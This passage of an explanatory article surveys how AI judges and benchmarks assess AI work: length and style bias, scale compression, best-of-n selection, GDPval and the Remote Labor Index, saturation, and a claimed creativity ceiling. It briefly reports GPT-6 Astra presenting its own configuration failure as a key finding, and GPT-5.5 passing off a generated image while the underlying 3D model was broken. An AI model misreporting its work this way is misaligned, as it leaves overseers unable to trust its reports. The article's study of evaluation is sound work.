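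A bias towards length is not universal. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by US school students and found that human graders rewarded length more than the models did. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for the human graders and 0.42 for the typical model. Length may mean different things in the two studies, since a longer student essay often contains a more developed argument, while Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers by padding them.

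### What controls for length and style do

Some public rankings of AI models adjust for length. They fit a formula to a large number of comparisons, such as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\beta$ is how strongly judges respond to extra length. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The adjusted win rate is the formula's result when both answers are equally long. A control for style adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold type.

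Suppose that A beats B in 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If the extra length of A's answers contributes 0.5 to that total, subtracting it leaves −0.09. The adjusted win rate is then 48%, which puts A behind B.

The adjustment assumes that length adds nothing of value. Warning Anna about the deadline would have made the adviser's letter longer, and adjusting for length could treat some of the credit for the warning as bias. The adjustment also can't remove a bias towards something nobody has measured, such as vagueness.

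### Unfamiliar solutions

An AI judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which a judge's verdicts depended partly on whether it had written the text itself. This bias would do the most damage when excellent work looks unlike anything a model would write.

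In an example from research mathematics, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 original problems from university mathematicians for *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. Each problem came with a correct solution by the problem's author and nine solutions by models, four of them correct. Four AI judges scored every solution from 1 to 10 without seeing a reference answer, and the researchers averaged each judge's scores over 64 runs.

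One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the correct solutions a higher average score than the wrong ones on 81% of the problems. But it scored the mathematician's solution above the average wrong one on only 49%. The other three judges did so on between 47% and 67% of the problems, and two reward models specialised in mathematics did so on 0% and 2%.

Son and colleagues think this is because the experts' solutions were often terse and relied on intuition, while the models' solutions had the usual layout. Graders arguably should mark down missing steps, but GPT-OSS-120B didn't do so consistently. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that it had scored above average and another method had scored low, and 80 of them also skipped necessary steps.

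Comparing an AI judge's ratings with human ratings may not reveal that the judge relies on style. One of the data sets Rao and Callison-Burch used contains answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on which of the two had written an answer matched 68.1% of the human ratings. The three AI judges they tested with ordinary language models matched 65% to 72%, and none was significantly better or worse than the rule. A judge that only recognised ChatGPT's style would have looked about as competent as one that assessed the answers.

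### How a compressed scale hides excellence

An AI judge can also rank answers in roughly the right order but score them too close together. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this scale compression on 258 essays by school students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion, and the average of their scores, rounded to a whole level, served as the human label. For each judge, Rao and Callison-Burch fitted a straight line to its scores against the labels. A slope of 1 would mean the judge's score rises by a full level whenever the human label does.

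The slopes ranged from 0.29 for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These judges also rarely gave high ratings. In the human labels, 36.3% of the ratings were at level 4 or 5, but no judge in this group put more than 4.2% there.

Some of the flattening comes from errors in the human labels. When one trained rater's scores are set against the other's, the slope is only 0.50. If the raters' errors are independent, about half of the variation in a single rating is real. For the average of two ratings, the share rises to

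$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

A judge that always reported the true level would therefore get a slope of about 0.67. By this rough correction, the judges registered between 43% and 66% of the real differences.

On a scale from 0 to 100, one step between these five levels is 25 points, the same as the gap between the steadily mediocre system A and the steadily good system C. The uncorrected slopes would shrink this gap to 7–11 points, and the corrected slopes to 11–17. The table shows how a judge with a slope of 0.44 would score all three systems, assuming it agrees with the experts about an answer worth 60.

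| System | Experts' mean | Range of about 95% of answers | Judge's mean | Range of about 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 to 66 | 60 | 57 to 63 |
| B | 60 | 36 to 84 | 60 | 49 to 71 |
| C | 85 | 79 to 91 | 71 | 68 to 74 |

The judge's errors would blur these ranges further. If those errors stay the same size while the gap between A and C shrinks to 44% of its true width, an evaluator needs about five times as many answers to tell them apart with the same confidence. B's best answers, which experts would score in the eighties, now look only a little better than A's.

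Compression also appears in Rangel and Davalos's study, which used a scale from 1 to 6. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human graders had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that human graders had scored 1. Only ten essays had a 6, so the 4.00 is a rough figure. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 50 essays in a separate test. Both agreed with the human scores about as well as human graders agree with each other, although the margins of error were wide. Compression may therefore be less of a problem with the best current judges.

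Compression also varies with the material. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) grouped essays by one human rater's scores and compared the AI judges with a second rater. This avoids the problem of noisy labels because the second rater's errors had no influence on the grouping. Compression was clear on two of four essay sets, absent on the third and reversed on the fourth, which contained long narratives.

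Some kinds of judge avoid the upper levels less strongly. Perplexity's Decider, another model that chooses among fixed answers, matched the learners' essay labels 51.0% of the time in its best format, almost the same rate as a trained rater. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't explain why it did so much better than the other judges.

Some judges have the opposite fault and give high scores too freely. In the mathematics study, Qwen3-235B scored 90% of the models' correct solutions above its own average for the problem, but also 53% of the wrong ones. Son and colleagues call this scoring overconfident. Because about seven in ten of these solutions scored above average, most of the scores must have been bunched towards the upper end, with a few much lower. This bunching leaves as little room to recognise excellent work as a compressed scale does.

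### Repeating a judge or adding others

Running a judge several times removes random variation from its scores, but leaves any bias in place. If a judge's scores are off by a constant $b$ and vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the expected squared error after averaging $k$ runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Sunkavalli had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below the human reference on average, and scores typically varied by about 43 points between runs. Using three runs instead of one would reduce the typical error from these two sources by only 3 points, from 194 to 191.

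The most lenient judge scored 30 points above the reference, yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the scores are overall, so it can't reveal this bias. Scores can also change when a developer updates the judge. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, so the same system would have seemed much worse after the update.

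A judge can give the same verdict every time and still often be wrong. Perplexity's Decider gave identical verdicts when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of their requests a few minutes later, but in its main format it matched only 47% of the human labels on the learners' essays.

Adding other judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with three ordinary language models' answers on the same cases. The models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Panels of judges never clearly beat the best single judge. Rangel and Davalos also found no benefit from combining models, because all of them compressed the range of scores.

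### Adjusting scores with human examples

When a judge compresses its scores into too narrow a range, an evaluator can stretch the scale afterwards, but this helps only if the judge detected which answer was better. Otherwise, stretching the scores will just magnify the judge's errors.

Rangel and Davalos tried stretching AI scores using 100 essays that people had already scored. They averaged the scores of the three best models and used the human scores to decide where each level should begin. On the remaining essays, agreement with the human scores was 0.621 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, little better than the 0.604 of the best single model without any adjustment. Adding essay length to the formula raised agreement to 0.758, about the same as between two human graders, but length alone, with no AI judge, reached 0.688. The formula predicts how people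 grade student essays, and using it to compare AI systems would reward them for writing more.

Human-graded examples seem to help most when they cover the whole scale. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search. Sixteen human grades per topic made the programs agree more with human assessors and removed most of the programs' bias towards high grades. More than half of the improvement came from the first four examples, one for each grade. Three passages that a search engine had ranked at the top made little difference.

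### Comparisons, rubrics and reference answers

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. This should work well for a judge that notices differences between answers but gives them similar scores. It doesn't prevent a preference for polish, since the AI judges that favoured flattery in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were making pairwise choices. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, and showing each pair in both orders guards against this.

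A specific rubric leaves the judge less room to reward a general impression. On the learners' essays, the ordinary AI judges did best on cohesion, where the rubric named things to look for, such as transitional words. They matched 36% to 45% of the human labels, close to a trained rater's 45%. On grammar, where the levels differed in phrases such as "some errors" and "many errors", they matched between 2% and 19%, compared with 50% for a rater. The two traits also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Rangel and Davalos cite earlier work in which example essays improved agreement substantially, while more detailed rubrics often didn't. A longer rubric probably helps only if it includes something the judge would otherwise miss.

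Asking a judge to score one criterion at a time also helps. When a judge scores several criteria together, its overall impression of an essay can affect every score. In Sunkavalli's test, using a separate request for each criterion roughly halved this effect.

An expert-written reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. If the reference for Anna's case mentions the August 2027 deadline, the judge only has to notice that the answer omits it. But the judge may mark down a good answer that takes a different approach, and it has no basis for recognising one that is better than the reference. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking the expert to list the points that any good answer must contain and letting the judge accept them in any form.

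For problems without a reference, Son and colleagues tested a solution by giving it to a model as an example and measuring how often the model then solved closely related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this test scored the mathematician's solution above the average wrong one on 83% of problems, compared with 49% when the same model judged the solutions. The test works only where such related problems exist and are hard enough that the model needs help. Ordinary judging did better on a set of easier contest problems.

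### What a judge registers but doesn't report

Haldar and colleagues tested whether the internal states of two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, contain more information about quality than their scores do. The judges scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Three experts had already rated the same summaries. The researchers recorded each judge's internal state just before it gave a score and broke that state down into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen of these features.

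On 320 summaries held back for testing, the probes usually agreed with the experts more closely than the judges' own scores did. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3's score | Gemma 3's probe | Qwen 3.5's score | Qwen 3.5's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
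| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The coherence results suggest that the problem is partly in how judges report what they notice. The fluency scores may be very poor simply because the rubric asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from 1,280 expert ratings and the judges had none. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and the test data. A fairer comparison would adjust the judges' scores with the same expert ratings. Probes also need access to a model's internal states, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial models.

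Haldar and colleagues found more features that marked bad summaries than features that marked good ones in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. When Gemma 3 judged consistency, 66 features marked bad summaries and 21 marked good ones. If this holds for other kinds of work, judges may be better at catching a bad answer than at telling an acceptable answer from an excellent one, since neither of those has an obvious flaw.

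### Checking a judge at the top of the scale

Developers often justify an AI judge by its overall agreement with people, but a judge can score well on that measure without recognising excellence. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, 85% of the essays had a human score of 2, 3 or 4, so a judge that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point of the human score on 85% of the essays. Rao and Callison-Burch found that giving the same answer every time matched 60% of the human labels in a data set of ratings of AI assistants' replies, more than any of their three ordinary AI judges did.

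Stricter measures of agreement help somewhat. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) examined 54 AI judges, and 36 passed a test based on correlation with human scores. Only 27 of those also matched human scores about as often as people matched each other's. Even this stricter test can miss failures on excellent work if the sample contains little of it. In the essay study, the typical model matched the human score on only 3% of the 72 essays that people had scored 5 or 6.

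A more useful check is to pair answers that experts consider excellent with answers they consider acceptable, all fluent and similar in length, and count how often the judge agrees with the experts about which is better. With 50 pairs on separate tasks, a judge that agreed on 35 would have a rate of 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. A rate near 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell excellent answers from acceptable ones, however often it agreed with people on the rest of the quality scale.

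## Comparing AI work with the best human work

Whether an answer is excellent depends on what it is compared with, usually other people's work on the same task. The evaluator's choice of whose work to use can decide the result before anyone reads the answers.

Suppose a system answers a request many times, and every answer is better than exactly 60% of the answers people would give. The table shows how often it beats each of four opponents.

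| Opponent | How often the system wins |
|---|---|
| The median person | 100% |
| One person picked at random | 60% |
| The best of five people picked at random | 8% |
| Anyone in the top tenth | 0% |

This system beats the average human on every run, but it loses to every expert if the experts are all in the top 40%.

The average person is a very low standard for Anna's tax question. Most people who sell a home have probably never heard of the five-year window, so almost any answer that explains it would be better than theirs. Anna would otherwise pay an adviser, so she needs to know how the AI's answer compares with a good adviser's.

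### Finding the top tenth of human work

An evaluator can compare a system's answers with people's by gathering human answers to the same tasks, written under the same instructions. Judges then score all the answers on one scale without knowing who wrote them. An AI answer's percentile is the share of human answers that score lower. The evaluator counts how many AI answers reach the 90th percentile, as a tenth of the human answers do by definition.

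The table applies this to the three systems from the first section, on the assumption that people's scores on the same tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 16. The top tenth of people's scores therefore starts at about 76.5.

| System | Mean score | Answers that beat the median person | Win rate against a random person | Answers in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
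| A | 60 | 91% | 60% | Almost none |
| B | 60 | 63% | 58% | 8% |
| C | 85 | Almost all | 96% | 99.8% |

A looks much better than B when compared with the median person and about the same when compared with a random person. Only the last column shows that B, unlike A, sometimes produces top work.

The result also depends on who is in the human group. The top tenth of students writing a story for course credit is a lower standard than the top tenth of published novelists. Small groups are also a problem, since the top tenth of 20 people is only two.

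### The best of a hundred attempts

A system that rarely reaches the top tenth may still get there if someone asks it often enough. Taking the best of n answers is therefore a test for a quality ceiling. If the quality of a system's answers to one task follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected quality of the best one is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma\, e_n$$

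where $e_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It grows quickly at first and then very slowly.

| Attempts | $e_n$ | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 78 | 90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 68 | 90 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 70 | 99 | 95 |

A gains only about two points between 100 and 1,000 attempts. To match C's average, it would need an answer more than eight standard deviations above its own mean, which in practice will never happen. A's ceiling under these conditions is therefore around 70. This ceiling is measured, and is separate from the argument that the mathematics of language models imposes one. B has the same mean as A but can produce excellent work.

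The formula breaks down in the last row, where it implausibly puts B ahead of C and within a point of the maximum score. Real quality may not follow a bell curve that far from the mean, so an evaluator should collect and score all hundred answers instead of extrapolating from ten. Estimating the best of a smaller group doesn't require assuming a bell curve. Reversing the order of the scores in the worst-of-k formula gives the expected best of three from ten scored answers. With the made-up scores in the section on repeated runs, that is 62.6 for A and 70.5 for B.

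The formula also assumes that every attempt is independent. Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers from a finished assistant amounted to about 1.8 different ones. If 16 attempts are equivalent to two independent ones, the best of them lies about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.8. $\sigma$ also has to be the spread within one task, because repeated attempts don't change how hard the task is.

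The assumption most likely to fail is that somebody can pick out the best answer. If a judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality among answers to the same task, and both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the judge's choice is

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\, e_n$$

When a perfect judge picks the best of B's 100 answers, the chosen answer is worth 90. It is worth about 75 if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' true worth, and 60 if the judge can't tell the answers apart. A disappointing best-of-100 result may therefore mean that the judge missed an excellent answer.

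An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake, by reporting the same score that was used to pick the winner. Suppose A's answers have a mean quality of 60 with a standard deviation of 3, and the expert's marks add random errors with a standard deviation of 4. The marks then have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest of 100 will be about 72.5. But much of that mark is probably due to a lucky error, and the answer's expected true quality is only 64.5. Having a different expert score the winner avoids this.

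### Creativity tests and the most creative people

Researchers have given language models several of the tests that psychologists use to score people's creative thinking. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave two of these tests to 14 models in February and March 2025 for *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork, and an automatic scorer rated the originality of the answers.

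Haase and colleagues had each model attempt the word task 100 times and compared the scores with those of 8,907 people. The average attempt was at the 60th percentile, but the models differed greatly. Llama 3.3 averaged the 82nd percentile and never fell below the median person, while a small DeepSeek model averaged the 23rd.

On the uses task, every model beat the average person, with mean percentiles between 66 and 78. But only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores, a level people reach about 36 times as often.

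There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. The human group had 151 members, so the cutoff for the top tenth depends on about 15 people. The 1,061 responses also appear to be whole lists of uses, because 14 models that were each asked for 100 uses per object would have produced many thousands of single ideas. If so, the test measured a list's average originality, and one brilliant idea among 99 ordinary ones would hardly have changed the score. That would make the result better evidence about the models' usual ideas than about their best.

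The two tests also give conflicting results about which models are creative. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best on the uses task but averaged only the 43rd and 36th percentiles on the word task. At least one of the tests must be a poor measure of general creativity.

Results for the word task have also varied widely. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always chose the most probable next word. Haase and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which GPT-4 scored at about the 83rd percentile, roughly 40 points above their own result for GPT-4o. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on the same task and found that models could beat the average person but trailed the most creative people.

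*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) gives the word task to more recent models and argues that the task measures only novelty, one part of creativity. It compares the models with two programs that involve no creativity, one that draws random words from a dictionary database and one designed with knowledge of how the scoring works. A high score from either would seriously undermine the test, because ten random nouns can be very different from each other and still be useless.

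*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons between people and models, whose findings contradict each other. Many of these studies had small human samples, and they differed in how they collected answers from people and from machines. They make it likely that models up to early 2025 were better than the average person at listing ideas but rarely matched the most original people. The studies are weak evidence about current models.

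### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

GDPval, the OpenAI study from the first section, compares AI output with the work of experienced professionals rather than that of the average person. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. About five reviewers checked each task. An expert needs around seven hours on average to complete one.

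The published comparisons cover 220 of these tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every task three times. Three experts from the occupation then compared each result with the professional's work without knowing which was which, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In September 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

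The figure has risen quickly. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models in it, but it also published the September result in which a competitor's model came first.

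The April figures appear to be the latest that compare models with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, includes only a version of the test that compares models with each other. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

### What a win rate hides

All these figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats wins alone and wins plus ties as separate measures. A score of 84.9% could mean roughly 80% wins and 5% ties, or 45% wins and 40% ties. Counting ties also puts parity above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied in a tenth of comparisons, each would win 45% and score 55%.

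The reference for each task is the work of one professional who is experienced but not necessarily among the best in the field. A perfectly consistent system that beat 85% of such professionals would be at the 85th percentile, still short of the top tenth. A more variable system with the same win rate might produce a lot of top work and some very poor work, as the table of systems A and B suggests.

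Experts also disagree about which work is better. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. As a rough model, suppose there are no ties, one piece of work in each pair is truly better, and every expert recognises it with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.71 when $q$ is about 0.82. By this reckoning, a system whose work was better on every single task would win only 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's 84.9% includes ties, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But scores in the eighties may already be near the highest this method can register, and further improvement might not show.

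Part of a win rate comes from presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy, including calculations. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a better prompt removed some of them. The comparisons also weren't completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

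Every loss also counts equally in a win rate. Most of GPT-5's losses were usable or disputed, but experts rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about three comparisons in five, so roughly one piece of its work in fifty was catastrophic. A system that lost half as often could still do more damage if its losses were worse.

Somebody has to find those failures, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this costs. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert redoes every attempt that falls short, the expected time is about

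$$109 + (1-w) \times 404$$

where $w$ is the share of attempts that are good enough. Using the model saves time only if $w$ is above 27%. GPT-5, at 39%, made the expert about 1.12 times as fast, even though it finished the tasks 90 times as fast as a person. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, slowed the expert down. The estimate assumes that the expert notices every failure, and it leaves out the cost of a catastrophic one.

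### The same models on other work

GPT-5.5 equalled or beat the professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but in only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs. It uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and 3D design. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier.

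Both tests measure whether AI work is at least as good as a professional's, so most of the gap probably comes from the type of work. GDPval tasks specify what the client wants, and the result is usually a document. Many of the freelance projects require skill with design software. In one, the client wanted a new 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with the stone changed to a different shape. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude up close.

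Another project shows how a polished result can fool a judge. GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. An AI judge built for the test put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human judges gave it, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety thinks such judges fail because they can't reliably operate the software needed to inspect the files. If a judge like that chose the best of 100 attempts, it could pick the one whose flaws were hardest to detect.

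Epoch AI judged models' work by its own employees' standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from the organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

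Hong and colleagues had removed one simple charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, so the models' failures were concentrated in work that needed more judgment. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard for employees. These results come from a single small organisation judging its own kind of work, but its staff know what good work looks like there.

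### When nearly every answer earns full marks

A test is saturated when most answers earn full marks or close to it. It then can't distinguish good systems from excellent ones, and a simple model of test questions shows why. Suppose the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - d)$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $d$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the formula for length. The table compares a good system with an ability of 3 and an excellent one with an ability of 5. The last column is the number of questions needed for the gap between them to reach twice its standard error.

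| Difficulty | Good system | Excellent system | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% | About 125 |
| 5 | 12% | 50% | About 10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | About 900 |

Both systems look nearly perfect on easy questions, so ten questions of the right difficulty distinguish them better than a hundred easy ones. A test can also be too hard to distinguish them, because both systems fail almost every question.

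OpenAI's results from April 2026 show the effect in real models. GPQA Diamond is the set of 198 graduate-level science questions that Ding used, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.6% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| GDPval, wins or ties | 84.9% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% |

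On GPQA Diamond, the three models are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, or about one question, so those scores alone would suggest that the models are equally capable. But on the mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests cover different subjects, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

Test makers respond by moving to harder tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a newer index that includes only the 40 hardest of 70 physics research problems. But hard tests don't stay hard for long. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 83% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4.

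A recent example is SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12% when the test came out in November 2026. Before the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). They argue that the test can distinguish between new models because scores are still well below the maximum.

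Low scores can also mislead. Some models refuse certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment on safety grounds, and each refusal counts as a failure. The legal and financial tasks are normally graded all-or-nothing, so an answer that narrowly misses gets the same score as a useless one. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out the three fields with refusals and gives partial credit for the legal and financial work. That ranking is probably better for judging how good a model's work can be, but someone choosing a model for biology needs to know about the refusals.

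An evaluator can also keep the same tasks and compare the system's output with stronger human work. If a system always produces better work than a fraction $q$ of professionals, it beats the best of $m$ randomly chosen professionals with probability $q^m$.

| Reference | System at the 95th percentile | System at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One professional | 95% | 99% |
| The best of 10 | 60% | 90% |
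| The best of 50 | 8% | 61% |

The two systems are almost indistinguishable when compared with one professional, especially if experts disagree as often as they did in GDPval, but the gap between them is 30 points when they are compared with the best of ten. Commissioning ten versions of a seven-hour task is expensive, and someone still has to choose the best one. Using one prize-winning professional per task might work almost as well for less money.

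Patwardhan and colleagues suggested another option, which is to replace the human's work with work from increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* does something similar with GDPval's tasks. It compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

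$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The scale fixes one DeepSeek model's rating at 1600. In November 2026, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had a rating of 1866, so it should beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. The next two models had ratings of 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of about 25 points, so the top three were effectively tied.

These ratings can keep rising as models improve, so they don't saturate the way a score out of 100 does. But they don't show how any model compares with a professional, and a model could rank first with work that a good accountant would send back. Adding work by several experts to the comparisons would fix this, because the experts would get ratings on the same scale as the models.

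## Whether the ceiling is built into language models

Repeated attempts can reveal a ceiling for one system under one set of conditions, as with system A, whose best answers levelled off at around 70. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, made the much broader argument that predicting the next word keeps every language model below a professional level of creativity. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he said that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that a language model "will always produce something average".

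### How Cropley arrives at 0.25

The argument starts from a standard definition, in which a creative product has to be both original and effective. According to Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Cropley scores each quality from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two, so a product that lacks either one scores 0. He then considers how a model might complete "The cat sat on the". "Mat" fits well but surprises nobody, while "growling cloud" is surprising but makes no sense. Cropley takes a word's probability as the measure of how well it fits, and treats novelty as its opposite. If effectiveness is $x$, novelty is $1-x$ and creativity is

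$$C(x) = x(1-x)$$

The score peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5, where its derivative, $1-2x$, is zero. A very safe word with an effectiveness of 0.9 scores only 0.09, and so does a wild one with an effectiveness of 0.1. Cropley compares the peak with the "Four C" model of human creativity, whose levels are mini-c, little-c, Pro-c and Big-C. He places 0.25 at the boundary between little-c (everyday amateur work) and Pro-c (professional work).

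The algebra is correct, and the argument behind it doesn't depend on the exact number. A person can see that an unusual idea works because they understand what it is for. A model trained only to imitate text learns which continuations are common. If it has no other basis for choosing good ones, it can find a rare and excellent one only by luck.

A theorem supports part of this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who are all equally likely to answer any question, and a model that learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. If $R_i$ is the average quality of expert $i$'s answers, the model's average quality is

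$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_k}{k} \le \max_i R_i$$

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't outperform the best person it learned from on average, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This ceiling applies only to the model's average answer under plain sampling.

### The straight line and the amateur level

Novelty may well fall as effectiveness rises without the two adding up to 1. Dolan notes that the straight line is a simplification, and the peak depends heavily on that line. In each row of this table, novelty falls from 1 to 0 as effectiveness rises from 0 to 1.

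| Novelty at effectiveness $x$ | Best value of $x$ | Highest creativity score |
|---|---|---|
| $(1-x)^2$ | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| $1-x$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $1-x^2$ | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Nothing about next-word prediction favours the second row over the others.

The comparison with amateurs is weaker still. A score of 0.25 can't be matched to a human skill level until someone has scored amateur and professional work on the same scale, and people don't judge whether a novelist is a professional by the probability of her words. Cropley's descriptions of the level also differ, since the press release puts it at "the level of an average human", which is lower than the threshold of professional work.

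The formula also has no term for who wrote the text. If novelty is always one minus effectiveness, a great novelist can't score above 0.25 either. To exempt people, Cropley has to assume that people can recognise a good idea by something other than its probability and that models can't, which is the point in dispute.

Dolan reports that Cropley also cites studies in which AI stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Those results, like the mixed creativity scores in the previous section, describe particular models, so they can't establish a permanent limit.

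### Unusual work made of ordinary words

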